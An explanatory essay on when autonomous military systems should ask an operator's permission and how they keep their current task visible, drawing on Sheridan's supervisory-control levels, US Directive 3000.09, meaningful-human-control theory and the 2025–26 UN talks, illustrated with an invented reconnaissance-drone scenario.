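# When an autonomous military system should ask its operator for permission, and how it keeps its current task visible

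## The problem and the basic terms

An autonomous military system is a machine that can carry out part of a mission without a person steering it from moment to moment. Examples include drones, ground robots, unmanned boats, some missiles, and software that sorts sensor images and proposes targets. Most of these systems still have an operator, who assigns the task and can usually cancel it. Designers must choose which decisions the machine refers to the operator, and how much of its work the operator can see between those requests. Engineers have argued over versions of this problem since the 1970s, in steelworks and air traffic control as well as in the military.

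In an invented example, one operator supervises eight unarmed reconnaissance drones that are searching a valley for rocket launchers. Within an hour, drone 3 meets rain and plans a new route that takes four minutes longer. Drone 5 detects vehicles under trees, but would have to fly 400 metres outside its permitted search area to look more closely. Drone 7 loses its radio link. Drone 2's software classifies a shape in a farmyard as a launcher. If the drone passed on the position, a nearby artillery battery could attack it.

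Suppose the system sends a request, meaning a message that asks the operator for a decision, before every action and waits for the answer. Drone 3 circles and burns fuel until somebody approves a detour that no sensible person would refuse. Four requests an hour would be bearable, but this system also asks about minor decisions. If each of eight drones adjusts its route every ten minutes, they produce 48 requests an hour, which take 24 minutes to answer at half a minute each. The operator soon learns that the answer is yes, and may approve the farmyard request out of habit because it looks much like the forty before it. The operator may also be searching for drone 7 when that request arrives. Drone 7 cannot send requests because its link is down, so the rule "always ask" gives it no instruction.

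Now suppose the system never asks for permission. The detour goes fine. Drone 5 crosses the boundary, which somebody presumably drew for a reason. Another unit may be flying or firing there. Drone 7 heads home or carries on, whichever its programmers chose, and the operator may not notice for a while. Drone 2 sends the farmyard to the battery as a target. The battery's crew may assume that the reconnaissance operator looked at the picture, while the operator may assume that the crew will check before firing. If the launcher is really a trailer of irrigation pipes, quite possibly nobody will find out before the battery fires.

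### Supervisory control and Sheridan's ten levels

The drone operator's job is an example of supervisory control, in which a person sets a machine's goals and limits, monitors its work and intervenes. The American engineer Thomas Sheridan drew up the best-known scale of supervisory control. Dekker and Woods reproduce its ten levels in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, a 1999 study of air traffic control. The levels run from a machine that gives no help to one that ignores its supervisor. The list below applies them to drone 3 and the rain, with the three that matter most in bold.

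| Level | What the machine does | Drone 3's detour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The operator plots a new route by hand |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | The drone lists every route around the rain |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | It lists the three best |
| 4 | Suggests one | It shows the best, and the operator enters it |
| **5** | **Carries out its suggestion if the person approves** | It flies the detour once the operator agrees |
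| **6** | **Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts** | It flies the detour after 20 seconds unless the operator stops it |
| **7** | **Acts, then always informs the person** | It flies the detour and reports it |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | The operator learns of the detour by asking |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it decides to | The operator may or may not hear of it |
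| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | The operator has no part in it |

At level 5 the system acts only if the operator approves. At level 6 the operator has a veto window, a fixed time in which to stop the action before the system carries it out. At level 7 the system acts first and then informs the operator, who can only try to reverse the action. A detour is easy to reverse, but a target report can be withdrawn only until the battery fires.

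The step from level 5 to level 6 is bigger than it looks because it changes what happens when the operator doesn't respond. If the operator is distracted, overloaded or cut off, the system holds back at level 5 but acts at level 6.

It also makes little sense to give a whole machine a single level. Drone 2 could, and probably should, run at level 7 for its route and at level 5 for passing on targets. The description "a level 6 drone" omits the most important information, which is what the drone does at level 6.

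Level 5 is called management by consent. The system proposes an action and does nothing until the operator approves it. Under management by exception, the system acts by itself, and the operator steps in only when something seems wrong. Level 7 is a clear example. Level 6 fits better under exception than under consent, since the action goes ahead unless somebody objects.

Management by exception is much older than computers. Dekker and Woods trace it to writers on factory management in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. One of them, Frederick Taylor, recommended in 1911 that an assistant read all the reports first and mark the unusually good and bad results, so that the manager could understand the state of the business in a few minutes. Designers of automated systems later gave the assistant's job to a computer.

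Dekker and Woods criticise the theory for never settling what an exception is. They distinguish exceptions from anomalies, which engineers had conflated. An anomaly is a departure from what people expect of the process, while an exception is a judgement that whoever is handling the situation is not handling it well, or soon won't be. Rain across drone 3's route is an anomaly. It becomes an exception if the detour leads drone 3 into drone 4's path or leaves it too little fuel to get home. Software can easily flag rain, but judging whether the drone is handling the rain well is much harder, and Dekker and Woods doubt that alarms with fixed thresholds can do it. Sheridan's list describes what a supervisor might do at each level, but not how the supervisor decides when to step in.

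### In, on and out of the loop

Journalists, officials and campaigners mostly use different terms. A person is "in the loop" if the machine waits for that person's decision before acting (roughly level 5 and below on Sheridan's scale). A person is "on the loop" if the machine acts by itself while the person watches and can stop it (roughly levels 6 and 7). "Out of the loop" means that the machine acts and nobody can stop it (roughly the top of the scale).

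These phrases are handy but imprecise. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), pointed out that "human in the loop" never appeared in US defence policy, although many people believed the policy required it. The Pentagon's 2023 revision of its directive on autonomous weapons does not use the phrase either.

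The term "human in the loop" has since appeared in targeting doctrine. According to a June 2026 Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a revision approved that April contrasts "human in the loop" systems, in which a human initiates actions, with systems in which AI initiates them and humans monitor. This sense is narrower than the usual one. If drone 2 proposes passing on the target and waits for a yes, a human is in the loop by the ordinary definition, but it is debatable whether the human initiated the action. A contractor could choose whichever reading suits its product. A specification is safer if it names the action, the person who approves it, and what the system does when no answer comes.

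### The three US weapon categories

The formal American terms come from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. They depend on who selects the target, meaning who identifies a particular target or group of targets for attack.

An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is a subtype designed to let operators step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, including when the weapon has failed. A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 analysis, matches "in the loop" roughly to the semi-autonomous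 category and "on the loop" to the operator-supervised one.

A semi-autonomous weapon may do more on its own than the name suggests. It may find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, choose when to fire and steer itself in the final approach to the target. The operator is required only to select the targets.

An operator may select a group of targets if the group is definite, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks rather than every tank of a certain model. Just Security describes a hard case in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones after a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter to find cover before the swarm arrives. Under the directive, it is unclear whether the drones may then hunt the tanks one by one, because the operator selected a formation that no longer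 exists.

A weapon is autonomous if it *can* select targets unaided, and semi-autonomous if it is *intended* to attack only targets an operator has selected, so one weapon can meet both definitions. The Department of Defense addresses this overlap partly through its approval process. A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from the special senior review only if it has no mode in which it is intended to operate autonomously, and commanders may not later move a weapon outside the exempt uses without specific approval.

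Whether the Altius 600 and 700, drones made by the American company Anduril, are autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons depends on the operating procedure. According to Just Security, the Altius can carry out an entire mission by itself, and Anduril has marketed it as having an operator "on the loop". Used that way, it is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. But Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that once the drone has identified a potential target, the operator must still decide whether to engage or abort, which would make it semi-autonomous. This evidence comes from the company's own statements, so it may not describe every unit's practice.

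Similarly, the Department of Defense counts homing missiles that lock on to a target only after launch as semi-autonomous. This classification depends on crews following tactics that make it likely that only the selected targets will be in the seeker's view when it switches on.

The eight reconnaissance drones fall into none of the three categories, because the directive does not cover unarmed platforms. But drone 2 may be about to start an attack. If an officer at the battery looks at the farmyard and selects the target, a person has still made the choice that the categories depend on. If the drone's report goes straight to a weapon that fires in response, the two machines together have selected and engaged a target, although the drone is unarmed and the weapon only followed the report. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues for treating the whole kill chain, the sequence of steps from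 finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system in its own right. That seems the prudent assumption for anyone designing drone 2's messages.

The definitions may also change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated June 5, ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. Anyone writing a contract around these categories should check which version is in force.

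### Asking and showing

The system has two duties that are easy to confuse, asking and showing. When it asks, it stops and gives the operator a choice, and the operator's answer settles the matter. When it shows, it continues to make the decisions but keeps its current task, its reasons and its next step visible, so that the operator can intervene without waiting for a question. A notification, which is a message that informs the operator and needs no decision, is a form of showing, as is a map with eight routes on it.

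In an example from the US Army Research Laboratory, the second duty applies without the first. Barnes, Lakhmani and colleagues (2019), in *Issues in Human‒Agent Communication*, describe planning software that picks a ground robot to watch a bridge. The robot falls behind schedule just as the task becomes more urgent. The operator can tell the software to give more weight to time, or propose sending a drone instead and let the software work out the consequences. The software never has to ask permission, but the operator has to be able to see that the robot is late.

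Dekker and Woods cite the opposite case, a 1976 report on newly automated steel plants. Supervisors there were meant to intervene but could see very little of what the automatic controls were doing. When something went wrong, they could not tell whether stepping in would help or would upset a correction the machine was already making, and they frequently let the fault grow.

An autonomous system must both ask permission and keep its current task visible, because neither duty can replace the other. If drone 2's request reads "Launcher in farmyard. Pass to battery?" and the operator has not looked at drone 2 for forty minutes, the system has formally transferred the decision to someone with almost no information to base it on. If the display clearly shows that drone 2 is about to report a target but the system sends no request, the operator may be looking at drone 7 and miss the chance to intervene.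 Missing that chance wastes a few minutes when the drone is taking a detour, but may lead to deaths when it is reporting a target. This is the basic reason the target report waits for an answer, while the detour goes ahead and appears on the map.

Barnes and colleagues also describe software that takes over decisions without waiting for permission when the operator is busy, and hands them back when the workload drops. This is a sensible way to spare the operator, but the system stops asking when the operator has the least attention left for checking on it, so the operator relies heavily on the display. US policy also sets some requirements for displays, including that a weapon's interface make clear which actions are the operator's and which are the system's.

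Drone 7 can do neither, because it has lost its link. The ground station can notify the operator of the loss and show the drone's last known position and standing instructions, but it cannot send the drone a new decision. Somebody therefore had to choose before takeoff what the drone would do if the link failed.

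## What meaningful human control requires of a system

Once drone 7 loses its radio link, only the person who wrote its instructions before takeoff has any influence over it. Since 2013, diplomats, lawyers and philosophers have argued over whether that influence is enough when a machine can kill. Most of them frame the argument in terms of meaningful human control, the demand that people understand and influence a weapon's use enough to be responsible for it.

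### From a campaign phrase to a checklist

The British campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into use. In *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper on British government policy, the group called for such control over individual attacks. Its later briefings based this demand on two premises. The first was that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. The second was that a person who presses a fire button because a computer indicates it, without clearly knowing what is going on, is not really in control. The second premise matters more to a designer because it rules out the operator who approves the farmyard report out of habit.

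The American defence analysts Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a definition of the phrase in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015). They said people must make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon, and must know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the action is lawful. Design, testing and training must also make their control effective in practice. They warned against a standard so strict that long-accepted weapons would fail it. An artillery crew, for example, can't recall a shell after firing it and often can't see where it lands. Their definition therefore requires an informed decision to use the weapon, but not continuous steering afterwards.

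Governments have never agreed on the wording. US policy uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", and some critics prefer the term "command" to "control".

### Tracking and tracing

The most developed theory comes from the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). In the debate about free will, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had argued that people control an action if it comes from a mechanism that is their own and responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted this idea to machines as two conditions, which they called tracking and tracing.

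Tracking means that the system's behaviour should respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. If the facts changed so that those people had good reason to want something different, the system's behaviour should change accordingly.

Drone 3 can meet this condition without asking its operator, who wants the valley searched and the drone home safely. The drone flies around the rain, and would have turned back if the detour had left it short of fuel. The condition is harder for Drone 2 to meet. Its operator wants launchers reported and farm equipment left alone, but if the software gives the same answer for a launcher and a trailer of irrigation pipes, the drone is responding to an outline rather than the operator's reason. A tester can check this by parking each object in a farmyard in turn and seeing whether the report changes.

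A request to the operator may fix the fault, because it puts someone who can tell pipes from rockets between the software and the battery. But if the operator says yes out of habit, without looking, the report goes out whether the yard holds pipes or rockets, and the request only adds a delay.

Tracing requires at least one person in the chain of design and use who understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what its use may cause. That person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for the results.

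The farmyard report could easily fail here. The engineers know how often the software mistakes trailers for launchers, but they have never heard of this farm. The operator knows the valley but may never have seen the error rate. The operator and the battery's crew may also each be relying on the other to check. An approval button doesn't fix this, because the person whose name it puts in the log may have understood very little. Longo (2026) warns in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a report on drone swarms for disaster response, that without explicit roles the blame tends to land on the operator nearest the system. Longo's standard is that people must be able to understand, contest and answer for what the system does, and a human in the loop does not guarantee any of that.

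Drone 7 may do better if an officer decided before the flight that a drone without a link should climb to 300 metres and fly home, knowing what else would be in the air and who would have to answer for a collision. Nobody approves anything after the link fails, but the tracing condition is still met, and so is the tracking condition if the rule still suits the situation. Both conditions require someone to understand which facts matter, whether the machine can detect them, and what happens when it can't, but neither requires a person to approve every act.

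The theory does not specify which reasons count as "relevant", and the reconnaissance operator, the battery commander and the farmer may have different ones. It also sets no threshold for how closely behaviour must follow reasons, so two engineers could apply the theory to drone 2 in good faith and disagree about whether it passes.

Some people read meaningful human control more strictly, as requiring a person to take part in, or at least oversee, each decision to attack. Wood, a researcher at Hamburg University of Technology, rejects that reading and argues that even weapons that select and attack targets with no human oversight at the time can be permissible. Tracking and tracing are compatible with that conclusion only if somebody understood the weapon and its surroundings well enough beforehand, which is hard to achieve in a valley full of farms.

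### The December 2025 draft

Governments have discussed the same problem under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 states parties. The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS), chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, spent three years on a text that might become the basis of an international instrument. Its draft, *Rolling text* (2025), is dated 18 December 2025.

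The draft covers any "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. Drone 2 and a battery that fires automatically on the drone's reports could together fit this description.

The central requirement is "context-appropriate human judgement and control". States should secure it by several means:

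- a responsible chain of command, in which a person assesses the legal obligations with due regard for ethics
- limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements
- a bar on the system significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention
- timely deactivation by people, or a mechanism by which the weapon deactivates or destroys itself

The draft also recommends understandable interfaces, training, and measures against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. It prohibits any use in which people cannot anticipate and limit the weapon's effects as the law requires. It does not require an operator to approve each engagement. The limit on engagements applies to those the weapon undertakes "autonomously", so the drafters clearly expected some attacks to happen without individual approval.

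### What changed before adoption

The group officially adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, though the delegates stopped the clock that evening and finished in the early hours of the 5th. The central phrase had become "control and human judgement".

The change of word order also affected the meaning. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of that week's debate, records the disagreement. Israel objected that the old phrase, "human judgment and control", read as a single idea, suggested ongoing human control over the weapon while it operates. Its delegate preferred wording that allows for judgement exercised through design, mission planning and the decision to activate. The United Kingdom argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls needed for lawful use. On that view, a boundary in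 the drone's software counts as control, provided that it reflects a person's judgement.

Campaigners wanted the word "human" attached to both "judgement" and "control". Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement to the same meeting, recommended this. Their concern is reasonable, because software alone can satisfy a requirement for "control" if nobody checks whose judgement it carries out.

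Singapore opposed a proposal that people should remain able to act on their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". Its delegate gave the example of air defence, where a missile may arrive within seconds, leaving a person no time to intervene meaningfully. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which often takes the stricter side in these talks, did not ask for constant control either. It argued that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly. On this view, who can still prevent a shell from landing on the farm matters more for the eight drones than who is steering drone 2.

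According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and other states weakened the text by insisting on late changes. The final version omits references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The last four terms were not in the December draft. Acheson's *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (2026) reported that some observers asked in January for wording on predictability, reliability and traceability. A later draft included all four terms, but delegates removed them in the last days.

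Human Rights Watch also objected that the final text refers only to international humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in war, while earlier drafts referred to international law in general. The chair described the adopted requirement as compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict", which could be broader.

The chair had already removed a paragraph on manufacturing, acquiring and transferring unlawful weapons. According to the United Nations transcript for 3 September, this was because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while the weaker "should" risked diluting duties that states already have. The same day, the chair softened a clause that required states to ensure that people understand these weapons. The new wording required only that people *can* understand them, because understanding itself is hard to guarantee. A version of this clause was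 among the agreed elements that the chair listed at a preparatory meeting a week later, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. It required that the use and anticipated effects of the weapons "can be understood".

The definition also changed, and the adopted version, quoted in Lundgren and Wood's *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), covers any system "capable of" finding, choosing and attacking a target with deadly results while no human operator intervenes. Lundgren and Wood consider this far too broad, since debris from an intercepted missile can also kill people. The chair explained, according to a United Nations transcript of 4 September, that the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designer intended. A manufacturer therefore cannot exempt a system by saying that a human is meant to select its targets.

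Much like US policy, the chair also distinguished between a specific group of targets that people have selected and a category within which the system chooses. An order to attack "any rocket launcher in the valley" names a category. If drone 2 and an automatic battery carried it out together, the officer's having given the order would not exclude them from the definition.

### Two more years

The report went to the treaty's Review Conference in Geneva in November 2026. The states agreed to spend two more years developing an instrument but did not decide whether it would be legally binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reported that the experts may recommend a binding protocol but have no mandate to negotiate one. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reported that some delegations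 objected even to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop".

Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reported that around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The convention works by consensus, so the majority could not outvote them.

Supporters of a treaty argue in part that it is urgent. Human Rights Watch and the Stop Killer Robots coalition point out that armed forces are reportedly already using autonomous weapons. Austria, which is also pressing for a treaty, wants legal clarity in place of many national interpretations. The ICRC (2026) wants any treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people directly, and to restrict the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as rocket launchers. That would rule out targeting a barn that fighters happen to be using,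 which the ICRC worries may have become civilian again by the time the weapon strikes.

Russia accepts that human control helps to ensure compliance with the law, but sees no convincing case for new restrictions and would let each state choose its forms of control. The United States also prefers national guidelines, and Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reported that the country sought flexibility on how people exercise judgement. Flexibility has some merit, because a rule that suits a drone over farmland could badly impair a ship's missile defence. But if each state chooses its own form of control, a state could count an operator's habitual approval as human control.

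Turkey joined the consensus on the report but opposed using it as the basis for a binding treaty. It stated for the record that "control and human judgment" creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. Turkey also reads the text as permitting autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within limits that a person authorised earlier, a reading that would easily cover Drone 3's detour.

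### Whether anyone can design from it

The phrase "meaningful human control" is too vague to build anything from, as critics commonly object. Lundgren and Wood note that Heather Roff, a scholar of the debate, has called it a "political concept" for getting states to negotiate. The objection is weaker against the clauses that diplomats have since attached to the phrase. The table applies clauses from the December draft to drone 2 and the battery. The requirements and their numbers are invented.

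| Clause | Possible requirement | What the designer must still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on targets, area, duration and engagements | Report only rocket launchers, inside the search area, before 16:00; after two reports, wait for new authority | Every one of these values |
| No significant change to mission parameters without a person | The software rejects any change to the target list, area or end time that a named officer has not confirmed | Which changes count as significant |
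| Timely deactivation | A cancel order reaches the battery before it can fire | The deadline, which depends on the shortest time from report to firing |
| Responsible chain of command | Each report carries the name of the person who authorised it | Who that person is, and who takes over if they are unavailable |
| Understandable interface | Trained operators can tell from the display what drone 2 will do next, and why | How quickly they must answer, and how many may get it wrong |
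| Measures against automation bias | Trials include false launchers and count how many the operators approve | How many is too many |

Some of these clauses were still changing in the final week. For example, the chair's proposals removed the reference to the number of engagements, and the ICRC and several states asked to restore it. The wording to cite in a contract is in the final report, which UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

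Other parts of the draft are hard to turn into testable requirements. An engineer cannot test for "context-appropriate" until somebody has described the context, and cannot test for "due regard for ethical considerations" at all. A specification can require that a person makes the legal assessment, with the picture, the map and enough time, but it cannot ensure that the person's judgement is sound.

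For a designer, the late removal of reliability and traceability from the UN text matters more than the removal of the reference to ethics. Ethics is an important principle, but a test could not have checked it. Engineers already know how to check the other two, by measuring an error rate and keeping a log. A buyer who wants those properties now has to write them into the contract, because the UN text no longer includes them.

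The delegates also disagreed about how firmly the clauses bind. Bangladesh complained that phrases such as "can limit" risk turning safeguards into options. Canada was content with such wording and did not regard the measures as cumulative obligations. The ICRC called the measures a minimum and said all of them were required, although the details would vary. The text sets no maximum area or time. A contract can settle the matter for a particular system by replacing "can" with "shall" and specifying those limits.

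## What military policy and doctrine say about asking and informing

American designers can already draw on mandatory wording in Directive 3000.09, the US policy on autonomous weapons. The directive has applied across the Department of Defense since 2012, and the department rewrote it in January 2023. It includes a rule for when a weapon must stop or consult its operator, and others on what its controls must show. It doesn't apply to the eight unarmed drones on their own, but a designer with no better model could still borrow its clauses.

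### Directive 3000.09, clause by clause

The Department of Defense kept some of its 2012 wording in 2023 and changed the rest.

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | Commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels" of it | Same |
| Constraints on an attack | The time that commander and operator intend | Time, area and other relevant constraints |
| If the weapon can't keep to them | Stop, or "seek" more operator input before continuing | Stop, or "obtain" it before continuing |
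| System status | "Traceable feedback" | "Transparent feedback" |
| Interface | Trained operators can readily understand it | Same, for example by showing which actions are the operator's and which are the system's |
| Switching functions on and off | Clear procedures for trained operators | Same |
| Lost or degraded communications | A semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform must not choose new targets | No such clause |

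The directive doesn't define "appropriate levels of human judgment". According to Just Security, American diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the weapon's operating environment. The directive requires weapons to be designed to *allow* people to exercise judgment, and a weapon can meet that requirement even when a tired operator exercises none. The requirement covers commanders as well as operators, so a decision made before launch may be enough. The clause therefore doesn't require a weapon to ask permission before every attack.

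The rule on stopping or asking is more useful. If a weapon can't finish its attack within the time, area and other constraints that its commander and operator intended, it must end the attack or obtain more input before continuing. The older clause said "seek" instead of "obtain". The change is small but helpful, because it makes clear that somebody has to answer the weapon's request. The older clause probably meant the same thing, since it also had the words "before continuing". Under the new wording, a 20-second veto window would be hard to justify, because an operator who stays silent has given no input.

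This rule works only if the weapon can detect that it is about to break a limit. Armed drone 5 would detect the edge of its permitted area. But if armed drone 2 mistook irrigation pipes for a launcher, it would detect no breach and so would never ask. The rule therefore can't replace a separate request for target approval.

The directive also does not favour stopping whenever there is doubt. Developers must reduce unintended attacks to an acceptable level, but under the directive's definition of failure this doesn't mean "never engaging targets". Some weapons that fire without asking for permission are exempt from the special senior review. These are operator-supervised defences against sudden or massed attacks on bases and crewed vehicles, and the 2023 version extended the exemption to the defence of drones and uncrewed vessels. Such weapons may target only equipment.

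The clauses on display are less detailed. "Traceable" feedback suggests a record that someone can follow afterwards, and "transparent" suggests a display that the operator can understand now, although the directive defines neither word. The 2023 text also requires technologies and data sources that the relevant personnel can audit and explain, which covers part of what "traceable" may have meant. Drone 2 could arguably meet the requirement to show "system status" by displaying its fuel, link and sensor settings, without showing that it was about to report a farmyard. The new example about the operator's and the system's actions helps, because it covers what the system *will* do. A specification should still name the current task, the reason for it and the next step.

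The off switch applies to individual functions as well as whole weapons. An operator might turn off drone 2's target reporting and leave it flying, which is far better than having to either tolerate the fault or shut down the whole drone. The directive sets no general deadline for deactivation. Its definition of operator-supervised weapons sets a rough one for that class, because the operator must be able to end an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable.

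Before the department fields a weapon that needs senior review, three senior officials must verify that its controls, training and procedures have demonstrably allowed people to exercise judgement. They must also check the interface, the status feedback and the procedures for switching functions off. The deputy secretary can waive this review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver doesn't cancel the design rules, so a hurried programme must still give its operators a readable display, though senior officials might not check that it does.

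### The missing rule on lost links

The Department of Defense's 2012 policy on autonomous weapons required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be designed so that, if communications failed or degraded, they would not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. The 2023 version has no equivalent requirement.

Part of the rule survives indirectly. A weapon that picks new targets after losing its link has an autonomous mode, and if its designers intended that mode, the weapon is not exempt from senior review. Developers must also guard against failures caused by degraded communications. The 2012 rule was never an absolute ban, because a weapon outside it could still go to senior officials for approval. But the old text stated the rule in one sentence, whereas a reviewer now has to work it out from several definitions, and the answer depends on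 what the designers intended.

Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the policy, told reporters that the 2023 revision was "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense (2023). That is fair for most of the clauses, but the revision deleted the 2012 rule that barred a weapon from selecting new targets after its link failed. The deletion matters to anyone building an armed drone that an enemy can jam, and a contract should restore the rule. The contract should also close a gap in the rule, which let the weapon continue against a target selected before the link failed, even if civilians had since walked up to it.

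### The American revisions of 2026

The Pentagon's April 2026 revision of its targeting doctrine anticipates AI initiating actions while humans monitor. This suggests a shift from management by consent towards management by exception, with fewer requests to the operator for permission. According to NDTV, the new chapter on the future of targeting also suggests that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. The chapter is a forecast and does not authorise any particular weapon.

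Other parts of the doctrine are more cautious. They warn against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and they keep commanders responsible for priorities, effects and timing. An appendix adds that automation does not replace "human thinking or proactive communications". The doctrine calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on AI but does not supply any. Although the document is unclassified, the public can read only the outdated 2018 edition and can't check whether the current edition specifies what the human monitor must see, or how soon.

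When asked about the new doctrine, a Pentagon official said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* included a similar statement from an official, who attributed the human in the loop to Directive 3000.09. But the directive never uses the phrase "human in the loop", and it includes a process for approving autonomous weapons.

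The officials may still be describing practice accurately. In July, Just Security knew of no reports that the United States had deployed fully autonomous offensive weapons. But practice can change without anyone amending a directive, and the officials' statement is too vague for a contractor to build from or a lawyer to enforce, because "critical operational decisions" has no public definition. The phrase surely covers passing the farmyard's position to a battery, but it may not cover the software's choice of which three shapes, out of forty, to show the operator.

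The White House memorandum set a deadline of 3 September for revising the directive. In March, the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed the January 2023 revision as the latest, and no newer one had appeared publicly by 6 December. The Pentagon may have finished a revision without releasing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. For now, a specification should cite the 2023 text by date and require the contractor to review the design when a newer version appears.

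The June memorandum gives some clues to what a successor might contain. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action, which doesn't require prior approval. Drone 2 could report the farmyard before informing the operator and still count as controllable, if the operator could withdraw the report before the battery fired.

Another passage requires contracts or other means to ensure that no company can disable an AI system on which troops depend, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. A supplier's remote stop switch would plainly be a problem. A software update that raised, without notice, the threshold at which drone 2 asks for help might also be a problem, and is the more likely of the two.

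Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, note that the memorandum places accountability in the military chain of command and not with outside regulators. Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, said he could imagine AI determining which targets to hit, but that humans must be confident it will deliver violence "only where we intend" (AP, *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans*, 2026). Congress may add its own requirements. A Senate committee has approved some, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

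That confidence depends on somebody checking how systems perform once troops have them. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed ten officials, each working on a different military AI project. Some of these projects identify targets automatically. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reported that three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, and four said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's own guidelines for responsible AI. Some projects were at an early stage, and the sample is small compared with the more than 300 under way. Still, without such monitoring, nobody learns how often operators approve a false launcher. The Pentagon division that teaches these guidelines had filled three of its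 ten authorised posts by February.

### Project Agincourt

On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a single headquarters for the military's scattered drone efforts. A team called Project Agincourt is to set it up. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the team aims to choose a commander by 7 January and reach an initial capability by 1 October 2027. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* described the command as still a concept, and some of the powers Hegseth wants for it may need legislation.

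The mission statement that Vincent quotes is about building affordable drones quickly and in large numbers, and does not cover permission requests or displays. The project will probably affect both through procurement, because the drone office behind it is to prototype a buying process that connects operators with developers and manufacturers and emphasises rapid testing. That could be good for displays, which improve when operators try them early, or bad for them if speed always takes priority.

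According to National Law Review, the Army has also ordered faster fielding of autonomous fires (artillery and similar weapons) and of systems for reconnaissance and target acquisition, both by the 2028 fiscal year. Drone 2 belongs to the reconnaissance programme and its artillery battery to the fires programme. If separate offices write the requirements for each, either office could easily leave the human check to the other.

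### Britain, NATO, Australia and China

British policy accepts limits set beforehand as a form of human involvement. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy paper on AI, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean that a person supervises the system in real time or sets its operating limits. The British delegate's argument in Geneva that human mechanisms are only one part of control fits this policy.

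Two other British documents deal more with the surrounding organisation than with individual requests. Joint Concept Note 1/18, *Human-Machine Teaming* (2018), is a non-binding paper that explores how future forces might divide work between people and machines. JSP 936 (2024), the ministry's directive on dependable AI, binds its staff and is mainly about managing risk and assigning responsibility over a system's life. It leaves engineers to decide whether drone 5 should ask before crossing its boundary.

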